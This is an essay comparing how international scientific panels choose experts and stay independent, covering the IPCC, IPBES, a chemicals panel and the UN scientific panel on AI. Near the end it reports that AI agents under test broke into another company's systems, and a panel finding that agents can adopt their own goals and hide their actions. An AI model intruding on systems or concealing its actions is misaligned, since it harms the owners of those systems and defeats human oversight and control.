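# Membership, nomination and independence in international scientific panels

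## What a scientific panel is and who can influence it

An international scientific panel assesses research for governments. Its experts read the published research on a question, judge how good the evidence is, and write up the result for decision-makers. They do no new research for the assessment. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. Thousands of volunteer scientists produce a round of its reports about every six years, which underpin the UN climate negotiations.

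An assessment is a judgement, and people disagree about who should make it. Someone has to frame the question, nominate experts, choose among them, elect the leadership, employ the staff, fund the work and approve the text, and each of these roles gives some influence over the result.

### States as members, or experts as members

The IPCC is an intergovernmental panel, so its members are states. They adopt its rules, budget and reports. The scientists write the reports but are not members. Hughes, in *Governments*, counts 195 member countries, of which only half regularly send anyone to meetings and about a quarter take an active part (the estimate of activity dates from 2009).

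The members of an expert panel are individual experts, who usually serve in a personal capacity. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a predecessor of the IPCC, was closer to this type. The two UN bodies that later set up the IPCC created it in 1986 with the International Council of Scientific Unions. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, describe the group as small, underfunded and arguably too distant from the policy process to have much effect. They also report that parts of the US government wanted official oversight of findings with such large consequences. A group with little money might have failed whoever its members were, so this case is not a clean test of the two designs.

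The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. As in the IPCC, its members are states, and they approve the summaries of its reports. Its founders modelled its rules on the IPCC's, with some changes, such as a fast track for certain assessments (Leclerc, *Procedures*). *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hughes, 2025) lists other fields where people have looked to the IPCC as a model, including chemical pollution and digital technology.

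Intergovernmental panels are organised in much the same way. In the IPCC, governments meet in plenary once or twice a year to take the formal decisions. They elect the panel's leadership, called the bureau, which includes the chair, the vice-chairs and the co-chairs of three working groups (on physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation). A permanent secretariat handles meetings, money and correspondence. Technical support units, which a host country or institution usually houses and pays for, help the authors. Each government deals with the panel through a national office called its focal point. Observer organisations, which range from UN agencies to campaign groups, may attend meetings and, in the IPCC, nominate authors.

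### From mandate to review

A panel starts from a mandate. The IPCC (2013) defines its task in its governing principles as assessing information relevant to the risk of human-induced climate change, its potential impacts, and options for adaptation and mitigation. Its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal with facts that bear on particular policies.

Each report then begins with a scoping meeting. Under the IPCC's written procedures (2013), the bureau of the relevant working group picks the participants, who draft an outline. The plenary decides whether to produce the report and, if so, sets its scope, timetable and budget. Governments can already influence the report at this stage. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws partly on her observation of plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, reports that some governments have opposed the term "fossil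 fuel" in outlines. Authors still have plenty of room in how they treat a topic, but they can more easily neglect a subject that has no heading.

The next step is nomination, which means putting a person's name forward. Governments do this through their focal points, and observer organisations and bureau members can also nominate people. Selection means choosing among the names. In the IPCC, the bureau of the working group that will write the report does this, and it may also choose experts who were not nominated but whom it knows from their publications. According to an IPCC fact sheet revised in January 2024, the bureaux filled 743 author and review editor places for the Sixth Assessment Report from about 2,827 nominations, or roughly one place for every four nominations.

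Governments can nominate IPCC authors, but the panel's elected bureau selects them. People often confuse these two powers and complain that governments pick the authors. No single government does, though each can leave someone off its own list of nominees and vote in the bureau's election. The member states also give the bureau general guidance on selection, and the bureau must report back to them on how it chose.

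The selected authors then draft the report in chapter teams. Coordinating lead authors run each chapter, lead authors write its sections, and contributing authors supply specific expertise. De Pryck describes them as working autonomously at this stage. The procedures require them to set out differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, with the arguments for each.

Outside experts review the first draft. Governments and experts both comment on the second, and each government sends a single integrated set of comments. Only governments comment in the last written round, which covers the summary. Authors reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the panel later publishes the replies (IPCC, 2024). Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments. The panel created the role of review editor after a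 dispute in 1996, when several American scientists and industry lobby groups accused lead authors of breaking the rules to weaken sceptical views.

### Line-by-line approval

The last step is the most unusual. Every IPCC report opens with a Summary for Policymakers, a short text that governments go through and agree line by line, which the IPCC calls "approval". The long underlying chapters get "acceptance", which means that governments endorse them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line. A third level, "adoption", means agreement section by section and applies to the longer part of the synthesis report, which brings together the findings of a whole round. The summary gets this attention because it is the part that others reuse. *The Politics of Approval* describes its sentences appearing in ministers' speeches, press coverage and the reports of governments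 and campaign groups.

An approval session usually takes a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing authors and bureau members on a podium. The chair opens a sentence or figure for discussion, delegations object or ask for changes, and the authors answer and suggest other wordings. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they and the authors may meet in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many are, the chair can set up a contact group, run by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Contact groups can last for days. Whatever they agree goes back to the plenary, and the sentence is accepted when nobody asks to speak.

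When no wording satisfies everyone, the rules allow the summary to note the disagreement, for instance in a footnote. Governments seldom like being named there and tend to ask for a line in the session's minutes instead. They can also agree among themselves to delete the disputed passage.

In practice, governments cannot change a statement over the authors' objection. *IPCC AR6 made easy*, a guide from the German climate-service centre GERICS, says that authors decide whether an amendment is scientifically correct. The written rule is weaker, since the section of the procedures on approval provides only that coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the main report. Concern for the IPCC's reputation seems to be mainly what protects the authors, since De Pryck notes that a change without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. She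 adds that authors come under strong pressure to compromise.

Authors have the least power over deletions. They can object that a proposed sentence is false, but they can't make that objection to a cut, and the procedures give them no veto over one that all the governments want. The philosopher John Broome, an IPCC author whose account De Pryck retells, saw governments nearly delete a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report of the Fifth Assessment. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides reached a deal the next day. The paragraph survived, but authors can't routinely threaten to resign.

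Governments have less influence over the chapters, and lead authors remain responsible for their content. But authors may have to change a chapter after governments have accepted it to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list such changes in writing. The full panel then formally accepts the report. It cannot rewrite a summary that a working group has approved, since every government could take part in the approval. The IPCC then publishes the report and posts the earlier drafts, review comments and authors' responses online, so outsiders can trace much of what changed during the written stages.

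### Independent of whom?

Calling a panel independent leaves out half of the claim. Independence is a relation between a panel, or a person on it, and somebody who might want to sway the findings. For an international panel there are at least five candidates:

- The expert's home government, which may employ her or control her research money. The IPCC's principles let the panel invite experts "in their own right", though it should tell their governments in advance, and those governments may nominate additional people.
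- The member states acting together. In the IPCC they agree the outline, elect the bureau and approve the summary.
- Industry. IPCC author teams may include company experts. The panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after critics had attacked its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, because the research centre he directed did consultancy for companies interested in cutting emissions. Leclerc notes that the disclosure form asks three broad questions and that the answers stay confidential, which is not how most expert bodies do it.
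- The funder, who can give less next year.
- The host, meaning the country or institution that houses the staff and often pays them.

A panel can have one kind of independence and lack another. An IPCC author takes part as an expert and not as her country's delegate, so on paper she is independent of her home government. The panel she writes for lives on government donations, and, as Hughes points out, its member states agree all of its spending and have the final say over whether it continues at all. It is plainly not independent of the member states as a group. (The paper status has its limits too. A scientist at a state laboratory has the same standing in the IPCC as a tenured professor, and possibly less freedom to annoy a minister.)

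This is why people who argue about independence so easily misunderstand each other. Someone who wants governments out of the nomination of experts is usually worried about an expert's home government, while someone who objects to line-by-line approval is worried about the states collectively. A reform that satisfied one of them could do nothing about the other's concern.

### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

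Independence is mostly a means to an end, which is that people believe the assessment and use it. The standard vocabulary for this comes from a group of researchers on science and policy. Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argue that efforts to bring science to bear on decisions are more likely to work when the information has three qualities at once. An earlier working paper by most of the same people, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, defines them at length:

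- *Credibility* is whether an actor sees the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- *Legitimacy* is whether an actor sees the process as unbiased and procedurally fair, with due regard for different people's interests and concerns.
- *Salience* is whether the information is relevant to the decisions an actor has to make, and whether it arrives in time.

All three depend on who is judging. A finance ministry and a university department may disagree about whether the same report is credible. Most users cannot check the science themselves, so they judge a report by who took part, which organisations backed the work, and whether the process seemed to let interests decide the answer. The composition of a panel therefore matters even to people who never read its chapters.

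The working paper also argues that each quality has a threshold, and that an assessment that falls below one of them can fail even if it does well on the others. Its example for salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. The assessment answered questions that the parties to the biodiversity convention were not asking, and they largely ignored it. The paper's example for legitimacy is the early IPCC, where participants from developing countries began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

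These three qualities can conflict. Involving decision-makers helps experts ask the right questions, but it can make the science look politically biased. Keeping the experts separate protects their credibility but may leave them answering questions nobody has. The qualities can also improve together. Adding scientists from developing countries to a panel that northern scientists dominate may bring in missing knowledge, more relevant questions and wider ownership of the result.

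Giving governments more control over who writes an assessment and what its summary contains may make them readier to accept it, but it may also make the assessment less accurate or less believable to everyone else. The framework gives reason to suspect this trade-off but doesn't establish that it exists. Cash and colleagues built the framework from a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and four original case studies, on water management in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. None of the case studies covers a global panel with states as members, and Cash and colleagues acknowledge in the working paper that they have found no formula for balancing salience, credibility and legitimacy.

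### A panel on global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill or gravely harm a large share of humanity, such as nuclear war or a very severe pandemic. Definitions vary, and *The Intergovernmental Panel On Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler, 2024) uses a strict one, limited to risks that could cause a global collapse of civilisation or human extinction. A panel on the subject would assess what researchers know about such events across many hazards, including how likely they are, how they might unfold and what could prevent them or reduce the harm. No such panel exists. *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023) proposed one that would not necessarily seek consensus but would report where experts agree, where they disagree and what remains uncertain. Replying to a reader under the 2024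 post, Bressler wrote that the panel was only a proposal and that he knew of nobody working to set it up. *Pathways to an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics* (Carlson, Trisos and colleagues) argues for a body that would cover only pandemics and draw on the experience of the IPCC and IPBES. Bressler's panel is "International" in the 2023 title and "Intergovernmental" in the 2024 one, and its founders would have to decide early on whether its members should be experts or states.

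## The case for letting governments nominate the experts

A panel whose members are states will almost certainly let them put forward experts. The IPCC and IPBES both do. People who defend this arrangement don't usually claim that ministries are good judges of science. Their argument is mostly about what makes a government take a report seriously, and it has four steps:

1. Governments are more likely to use findings that they helped to commission.
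2. Nominating experts gives each state a stake in the work.
3. Governments only propose names and an expert bureau picks from them, so the final choice stays scientific.
4. National offices know of good experts whom international networks miss.

These arguments all have some merit, but some are reasons to give governments a role somewhere in the process, and only the fourth is specifically about finding candidates.

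### The four steps

Hughes reports that many people inside the IPCC see government membership as key to the relevance of its reports and their effect on what governments do. Since governments agree on the outline, the authors answer questions that governments asked. This is a decent argument for including governments in the scoping meeting, but a weaker one for letting them nominate experts, because they could agree on the questions and leave the nominations to someone else.

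Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who was the IPCC's first chair, gave the classic statement of the second step. Many countries, he said, "simply do not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". He had reason to worry, because only 30 countries sent delegates to the IPCC's first session in 1988, although every member of its two parent organisations could attend. The IPCC then set up a trust fund to pay for delegates and authors from poorer countries. But Bolin was talking about participation, and scientists can participate without their government having nominated them. His argument supports government nomination only if a government trusts scientists more when it has nominated them. That seems plausible, especially where a government regards some of its own scientists as opponents.

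John Zillman, an Australian meteorologist who took part in the IPCC from its early years, defended an even closer mix of government and scientific roles. At first, the chairs of the working groups were also their countries' principal delegates where possible, and Zillman credited this overlap with "the harmonious resolution of difficult situations". His account is an insider's recollection of a much smaller organisation, and the IPCC has since separated the roles of delegates and bureau members more clearly.

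Nomination can also give governments a stake in a panel's work through the money and staff time they spend. In a letter to focal points, the IPCC (2025) estimated the authors' workload at several months on top of meetings, and asked governments and observer organisations that could afford it to pay for their own authors' travel. A ministry that has searched for candidates and paid for their flights presumably gives the drafts more attention.

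The third step makes the others safe. The IPCC lists its method of choosing author teams among its protections against special interests, alongside review and its conflict-of-interest policy. The fourth step is about people such as a hydrologist at a provincial institute who publishes in Spanish and has never met anyone on the bureau, but who may well be known to her country's environment ministry.

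The political scientist Peter Haas rejects this view entirely. According to Hughes, Haas sees the IPCC as an attempt by governments to regain control over scientists and over a diplomatic process that had moved too fast for them in the 1980s. If he is right, some governments may want a stake in the work so they can slow it down. Hughes prefers a more favorable theory of the IPCC but concludes that Haas's criticism cannot be completely dismissed.

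### How the IPCC filled its latest author teams

The process is documented in unusual detail for the Seventh Assessment Report, which the IPCC is now writing, because all three working groups published accounts of it.

On 7 March 2025 the secretary of the IPCC called for nominations of authors and review editors, with a deadline of 17 April. Scientists could not submit their own names directly. The IPCC (2025) told them to contact the focal point of their government or of an observer organisation, who could then enter their names and detailed CVs in an online tool.

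National offices therefore make the first selection, assessing the applications and sending the IPCC a subset (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). In its procedures (Appendix A to its principles), the IPCC asks governments to identify "appropriate experts" for each area of the report but doesn't tell them how. It also asks bureau members to help focal points in their own regions find people, mainly so that developing countries are properly represented. Before the 2025 deadline, the working groups also ran almost 20 regional webinars to explain the process to possible candidates.

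After the deadline, each working group's technical support unit compiled the nominations for its bureau. The groups then went about it somewhat differently:

- In Working Group I (physical science), according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025), bureau members had three weeks to pick 15 people per chapter from the full list, and then cut that to about nine. The co-chairs suggested teams, the members commented, and they settled the list in Geneva on 1 July.
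- In Working Group II (impacts and adaptation), each bureau member picked 60 names across the whole report, and the co-chairs built teams from the combined list. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025) adds that they went back to the full list when a team lacked some expertise or region.
- In Working Group III (mitigation), bureau members ranked the nominees independently for nearly six weeks before they met to discuss them, as the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025) describes. Ranking first and talking later probably makes it harder for one forceful member to steer the result.

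All three bureaux used the same criteria, which are aims rather than quotas. An author team should reflect a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views, a spread of regions, a mix of people with and without IPCC experience, and gender balance. Only the regional criterion includes a number, which is at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more.

On 2 July the groups presented their choices to the full bureau. Working Group II began inviting people the following week and gave its list to the secretariat in August for circulation to focal points. Governments therefore learned the result after the invitations had gone out, and none could veto a name. However, bureau members may bring a representative of their government to sessions of the full bureau, so countries that hold seats can observe them.

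### Does the bureau really choose?

If the bureau mostly passed on what governments sent, the third step of the argument would fail. The numbers suggest that it doesn't.

For the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2018) invited 721 experts from 2,858 nominees, or about one in four. (The IPCC's figure of 743 is a later count.) For the Seventh, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 from 3,771, or fewer than one in five. The second ratio somewhat understates each person's chances, because 3,771 is the sum of the three working groups' totals. Many people were counted more than once because they were candidates for more than one group.

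A bureau that can turn down four nominations out of five has a lot of freedom. It also used it, as the groups' counts show:

| | Nominations | Selected | Women among nominations | Women among selected | Newcomers among nominations | Newcomers among selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working Group I | 1,019 | 193 | 32% | 43% | 83% | 61% |
| Working Group II | 1,541 | 249 | 44% | 52% | 83% | 65% |
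| Working Group III | 1,211 | 222 | 37% | 41% | 56% | 60% |

In all three groups women made up a larger share of the authors than of the nominations. The columns on newcomers are more interesting for the argument. In Working Groups I and II a newcomer is someone who has never been an IPCC lead author, coordinating lead author or review editor, and more than four in five nominations were for such people. That fits the claim that a broad call turns up people outside the usual network. But the two bureaux then leaned heavily towards people they already had on file. In Working Group I, about 43% of the nominations of experienced people succeeded, against 14% for newcomers. (Working Group III shows no such gap, though its report doesn't define "new", so the figures may not be comparable.)

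Experienced candidates may have been better qualified, or the bureau may have preferred people it knew. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a national office that finds an unknown expert still has to persuade the bureau to select them.

The groups also don't break their nominations down by who made them, so outsiders can't check whether a government's nominee is more likely to be selected than an equally good candidate from an observer organisation. The only evidence comes from Future Earth, an international research network. Five of the 27 researchers it nominated for the Seventh Assessment were selected. That is 19%, almost the same as the overall rate, but the sample is small.

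A bureau that chooses freely may still not choose neutrally. Pielke (2025), in *A Takeover of the IPCC*, argues that the names on the chapter on regional climate and extremes point to a change of method, away from looking for long-term changes in weather statistics and towards estimating how far climate change contributed to particular events. This is an opinion piece, written within days of the list's release, and it predicts a chapter's content from a list of names. People can check the prediction once the working group reports start appearing, which should be in mid-2028. His complaint is about the bureau, though, so it could be correct without any government having done anything wrong, and taking nomination away from governments wouldn't address it.

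### IPBES and the chemicals panel

IPBES lets a wider range of groups nominate experts than the IPCC does. Under its guide to producing assessments, governments, the scientific community and other stakeholders can all nominate them. When IPBES called for experts for its second global assessment, the InterAcademy Partnership (2023), a network of science academies, pointed out that a nominating body did not need observer status, which the IPCC requires. The nominee fills in the form, and the government or organisation then approves it.

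IPBES's Multidisciplinary Expert Panel selects the experts. For the team that scoped the second global assessment, IPBES listed the government or organisation that nominated each expert beside the expert's name. This takes almost no effort, and it lets outsiders ask questions about nominations that they can't ask about the IPCC's author teams.

People who follow IPBES often describe an 80/20 rule, under which other bodies' nominees can fill at most about 20% of the places and governments' nominees fill the rest. That figure is unconfirmed and needs checking against decision IPBES-3/3, in which IPBES adopted its procedures. If the limit exists, the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel presumably applies it, since the panel selects the experts. The effect would be a bit odd, because almost anyone could nominate experts but most of the places would go to governments' nominees.

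Gaps in expert groups are a problem for both the IPCC and IPBES. According to the IPBES guide, members of its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel and bureau help to identify people to fill them, much as in the IPCC, and a formal procedure (decision IPBES-4/3) allows extra nominations when the first pool is too unbalanced. The selectors say they aim for regional and gender balance "within the limits of the pool of nominations received". In a paper for the ninth plenary, the IPBES secretariat analysed past selections by region and gender but admitted that it had not systematically recorded experts' disciplines. Its figures could therefore have missed a shortage of economists in a group of biodiversity experts.

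The newest panel of this kind is less useful as a model. Governments established the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in June 2025, after a week of what the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) calls often difficult deliberations. The founding document sets out the panel's basic structure. Before the first plenary, in February 2026, *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel*, by the campaign network IPEN, listed the conflict-of-interest policy and other procedures as drafts for the meeting to consider. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) records that the plenary elected a chair and most of a bureau but could not agree on its rules and fully completed none of its expected work. The panel therefore appears to have ended its first meeting without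 a settled way of nominating experts.

### Governments that nominate nobody, or only friends

The argument for government nomination assumes that governments will try to nominate experts. Many don't, often because they lack the staff. An IPCC survey found that only about half of the developing-country focal points that replied had nominated anyone for the Fourth Assessment Report, compared with more than 90% of those in developed countries. For the Seventh Assessment, the Working Group II nominees came from 117 countries, so nearly 80 of the IPCC's 195 members had no candidate in the largest of the three working groups' nominee pools.

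When a government nominates no one, its scientists' names can still reach the bureau by the other routes. Scientists can also move abroad. Tandon reports IPCC scientists saying that experts from the global south often find it easier to apply through institutions in the north, and almost half of the 59 authors listed under the United Kingdom are citizens of other countries. But all of these routes work best for scientists who already have international connections. Scientists without contacts abroad, whom national offices are supposed to find, therefore lose most when those offices do nothing.

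Where a focal point sits in government also matters. Hughes notes that in developing countries it is more often in the meteorological service than in an environment or climate department. Staff there probably know the country's atmospheric physicists but may not know who its good health economists are.

A government can also fail by nominating only people it trusts to be loyal. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC in 2010, reported complaints from developing-country scientists that focal points sometimes gave political considerations more weight than scientific qualifications.

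The bureau can solve part of this problem. If a ministry nominates a weak scientist because he is loyal, his CV will show the weakness, and the bureau has four other candidates for the place. A loyal candidate who is also a good scientist will get through, and arguably should. Tandon finds that thirteen Seventh Assessment authors work at Saudi institutions, including one employed by the oil company Saudi Aramco. Where people work is poor evidence of what they will write, and only five of the thirteen are Saudi citizens. But the bureau evidently doesn't exclude people because their employer has a large interest in the findings.

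The half it can't deal with is omission. The bureau never sees the CV of someone the ministry left out, unless that person arrives by another route. And the regional criterion gives some ministries more power than others. Where hundreds of good candidates apply, no single office controls much. Where a chapter needs an author from a region with few nominees, whoever compiled the short list has nearly made the choice. (Working Group II took 23% of its African nominations and 9% of its Asian ones, which gives some idea of how much the pressure varies.)

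So the third step of the argument, that selection by a bureau keeps the choice scientific, holds only if the bureau can get names from somewhere other than the government concerned.

### How American scientists got into the Seventh Assessment

The United States tested that condition in 2025. Its government normally invited scientists to apply for nomination through a notice in the Federal Register, its official journal. In February it did not attend the IPCC plenary in Hangzhou, the first US absence in the panel's history according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. The State Department then nominated nobody. The health researcher Kristie Ebi said in Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC Despite the Administration Pulling Out* that there were other ways to be nominated, but that nominators had to know who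 was willing and authors would have to find their own funding.

Some universities already had the IPCC observer status they needed to nominate experts. Ten of them and other research institutions formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC in March, soon after the missed plenary, as Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reported. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, hosts the alliance. The organisers had begun setting up a web portal for candidates in late February, before they knew whether there would be a federal process. By the April deadline the alliance had nominated more than 280 people (AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* gives both 282 and 284).

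It is hard to say exactly how well this worked because the published counts disagree. Tandon finds 55 authors based at US institutions in the Seventh Assessment, down from 74 in the Sixth. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work on Key Global* gives 46 American researchers, and quotes Pamela McElwee, the Rutgers professor who helped run the nominations, as saying that the total was as high as in the previous cycle. AGU's figure of more than 70 includes committee members, and covers US citizens as well as people based in the country. Tandon's comparison is the most useful because it counts the two cycles as consistently as possible. By her count, the US share of authors fell from about 10% to 8%.

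That is a surprisingly small drop for a country whose government had stopped taking part. Some of it might have happened anyway, since the IPCC appointed fewer authors overall and more of them from developing countries. McElwee also thinks the loss of federal support can't explain the whole drop, and says she isn't worried about having fewer Americans because that made space for others. Nobody has published how many of the alliance's nominees became authors, and some of the 55 may have come in through other observer organisations or the bureau itself.

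The fall was much steeper inside the government. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal agency for weather and ocean science, had eight authors in the Sixth Assessment. In the Seventh it has one, who is listed as having retired at the end of April 2025. The agency accounts for seven of the 19 authors that the United States lost between the two reports. Tandon cites a report that President Trump had ordered scientists there to stop work on IPCC assessments. A government scientist nominated by a university still needs the government's permission to take part.

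This case fits poorly with the second step of the argument, that nominating experts gives a government a stake in the panel. According to AGU, every earlier administration had nominated experts, and the United States had more authors than any other country in the Sixth Assessment. If nominating experts tied governments to the panel, the United States should have been tied more closely than most. Yet it stopped attending, and in January 2026 it announced that it meant to withdraw. This is only one government, and Bolin was thinking mainly of poorer countries that had never had a real part in the work. Still, the stake that comes from nomination seems weak enough for a new government to ignore.

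The evidence is more encouraging for the condition on the bureau's choice. A second route kept most of the country's scientists in the process, and its organisers got it running in about six weeks. But they had advantages that are rare elsewhere: universities that already held observer status, a scientific society to run the office, donors to pay for travel, and professors with tenure. A rule that lets observer organisations nominate people may help very little in a country whose only research university is state-owned. The bureau would have to look for candidates there itself.

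## The case for choosing experts independently of governments

The American universities found a way around one government that had stopped nominating scientists. A more thorough remedy is to take nominations away from all governments and let experts put themselves forward. The main argument for this is that an expert who needed her ministry's nomination, and will need it again for the next report, has a reason not to embarrass the ministry. Even if nobody threatens her, she can decide that a contested sentence isn't worth the trouble. An expert who owes her seat to no government doesn't have that reason, so she should find it easier to report something that governments would rather not hear.

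Supporters also argue that independent selection makes it harder for governments to exclude critics by not nominating them, a problem an IPCC bureau can't fix by itself. A ministry can quietly leave a critic off its list, but it can't stop her from answering a public call (though it can put pressure on her if it employs her). Supporters add that selectors who see every candidate can choose on merit, and that a panel works faster when it doesn't have to wait for governments.

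The case for choosing experts independently of governments was hard to test until recently, because the best-known panels had states as members. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a global panel whose members are individuals, and it has now existed for about a year, long enough to check some of these claims.

### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

The panel's founding document is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. It provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and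 members must keep doing so. The resolution bars UN employees from membership and allows at most two members with the same nationality or the same affiliation.

The Secretary-General's call for candidates was open to anyone and ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. On 4 February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres announced the 40 people he was recommending to the Assembly, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

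That is about one place for every 65 applications, while the IPCC selected nearly one in five candidates for its latest author teams. This comparison slightly overstates how much more selective the AI panel was, because national offices had already screened many of the IPCC's candidates.

An open call determines only who can apply. UN officials then cut the 2,600 names to 40. The three reviewing bodies also supply staff to the panel's secretariat, so they helped choose the people their staff would work for. Even without any sinister motive, an agency might well prefer members who are easy to get on with.

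Governments still had a role in the selection, since the resolution asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The United Nations repeats that phrase in its FAQ but doesn't explain how much weight the nominations carried or which of the 40 experts governments had nominated. IPBES was more open about the experts who scoped its second global assessment, listing who had nominated each one.

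The claim about merit also needs qualifying, because Guterres had to weigh expertise against disciplinary, geographical and gender balance, and could pick no more than two people of any nationality. China, Germany and the United States got two each, and 34 other countries got one. But the limit applies to nationality, not where people work. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows that at least seven of the 40 have posts at American universities, including the members listed under Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. So the rule probably excluded fewer good American-based researchers than it first seems.

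### The vote in the General Assembly

The Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026. Such appointments can be made without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members took no recorded position.

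The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", which is an objection to having such a body at the UN at all. The United States also complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, the Inquirer reports, and about international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The complaint about transparency has some merit, whatever the motive, because the UN has disclosed only the criteria and the number of applicants. Still, a different selection method probably would not have won American support, since the same administration had stayed away from the IPCC, where governments have more control over the reports.

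Ukraine's objection was narrower. It supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, citing a potential conflict of interest because of his links to Russian institutions, including a managerial role at a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations lists the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Serving "in a personal capacity" may do little to make an expert independent of a government. Neznamov doesn't represent Russia on the panel, but the Russian government nominated him and a bank it controls employs him.

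Mexico welcomed the balance of the list and regretted that anyone had "requested" a vote "on the list as a whole". The single vote helped protect independence by preventing states from rejecting individual experts they disliked. It also meant Ukraine could not oppose one candidate without withholding support from the other 39.

The British representative urged the members to agree among themselves on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

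Governments don't always treat members as independent individuals, even members they approve of. Four months later, Brazil told the Assembly that it was pleased with the Brazilian member's appointment and that she embodied an approach Brazil had consistently advocated, though she hadn't asked for this endorsement.

### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report describes a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The members worked in seven thematic groups, and every member had access to every group's drafts. They had "full discretion" over the content, and neither the UN nor its member states approved the text. As UN experts on mission, all members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

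The AI panel produced its short preliminary text in four months, whereas the IPCC selected authors for its working group reports in July 2025 and expects to start publishing those reports in mid-2028. The panel was faster because its text was short and governments had no drafts to comment on and no summary to approve. Choosing experts without governments did not save time. The panel took about four and a half months to get from its open call to 40 appointments, while the IPCC took just under four to get from its call for nominations to more than 600 authors.

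The panel also saved some time by leaving out steps that don't involve governments. It describes its report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, told the General Assembly in June that the panel might set up a mechanism for that consultation. The IPCC sends its first drafts to outside experts for review before governments see them. A panel could keep that review and drop government approval, but its report would take longer than four months.

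More encouragingly, the preliminary report contains much that powerful states and companies might have wanted to soften. It puts the United States' share of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%, and warns that concentrating AI in so few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". It also finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision, will follow their instructions.

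In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The announcement concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. It added that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans can reliably control such systems.

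An intergovernmental panel would probably have struggled to publish such a judgement about a named company within months, with the company's home government taking part. The judgement is a better test of independence from industry than from states, though, because OpenAI had the most to lose. The panel also still depends on states as a group. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review in its eighty-second session, in 2027. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gives May 2027 as the date of the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting that the panel's next annual report will inform. The panel will therefore report to governments in the same year that they may consider its future.

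Excluding governments didn't end the bargaining over text. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters the panel had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding. She had been franker at a briefing in June, according to the automatically generated transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). "Consensus has a cost", she said, because 40 people who must agree "build toward the center". She told the delegates to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also thought that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. If she's right, some of the caution that critics blame on governments comes from asking a large and varied group to agree.

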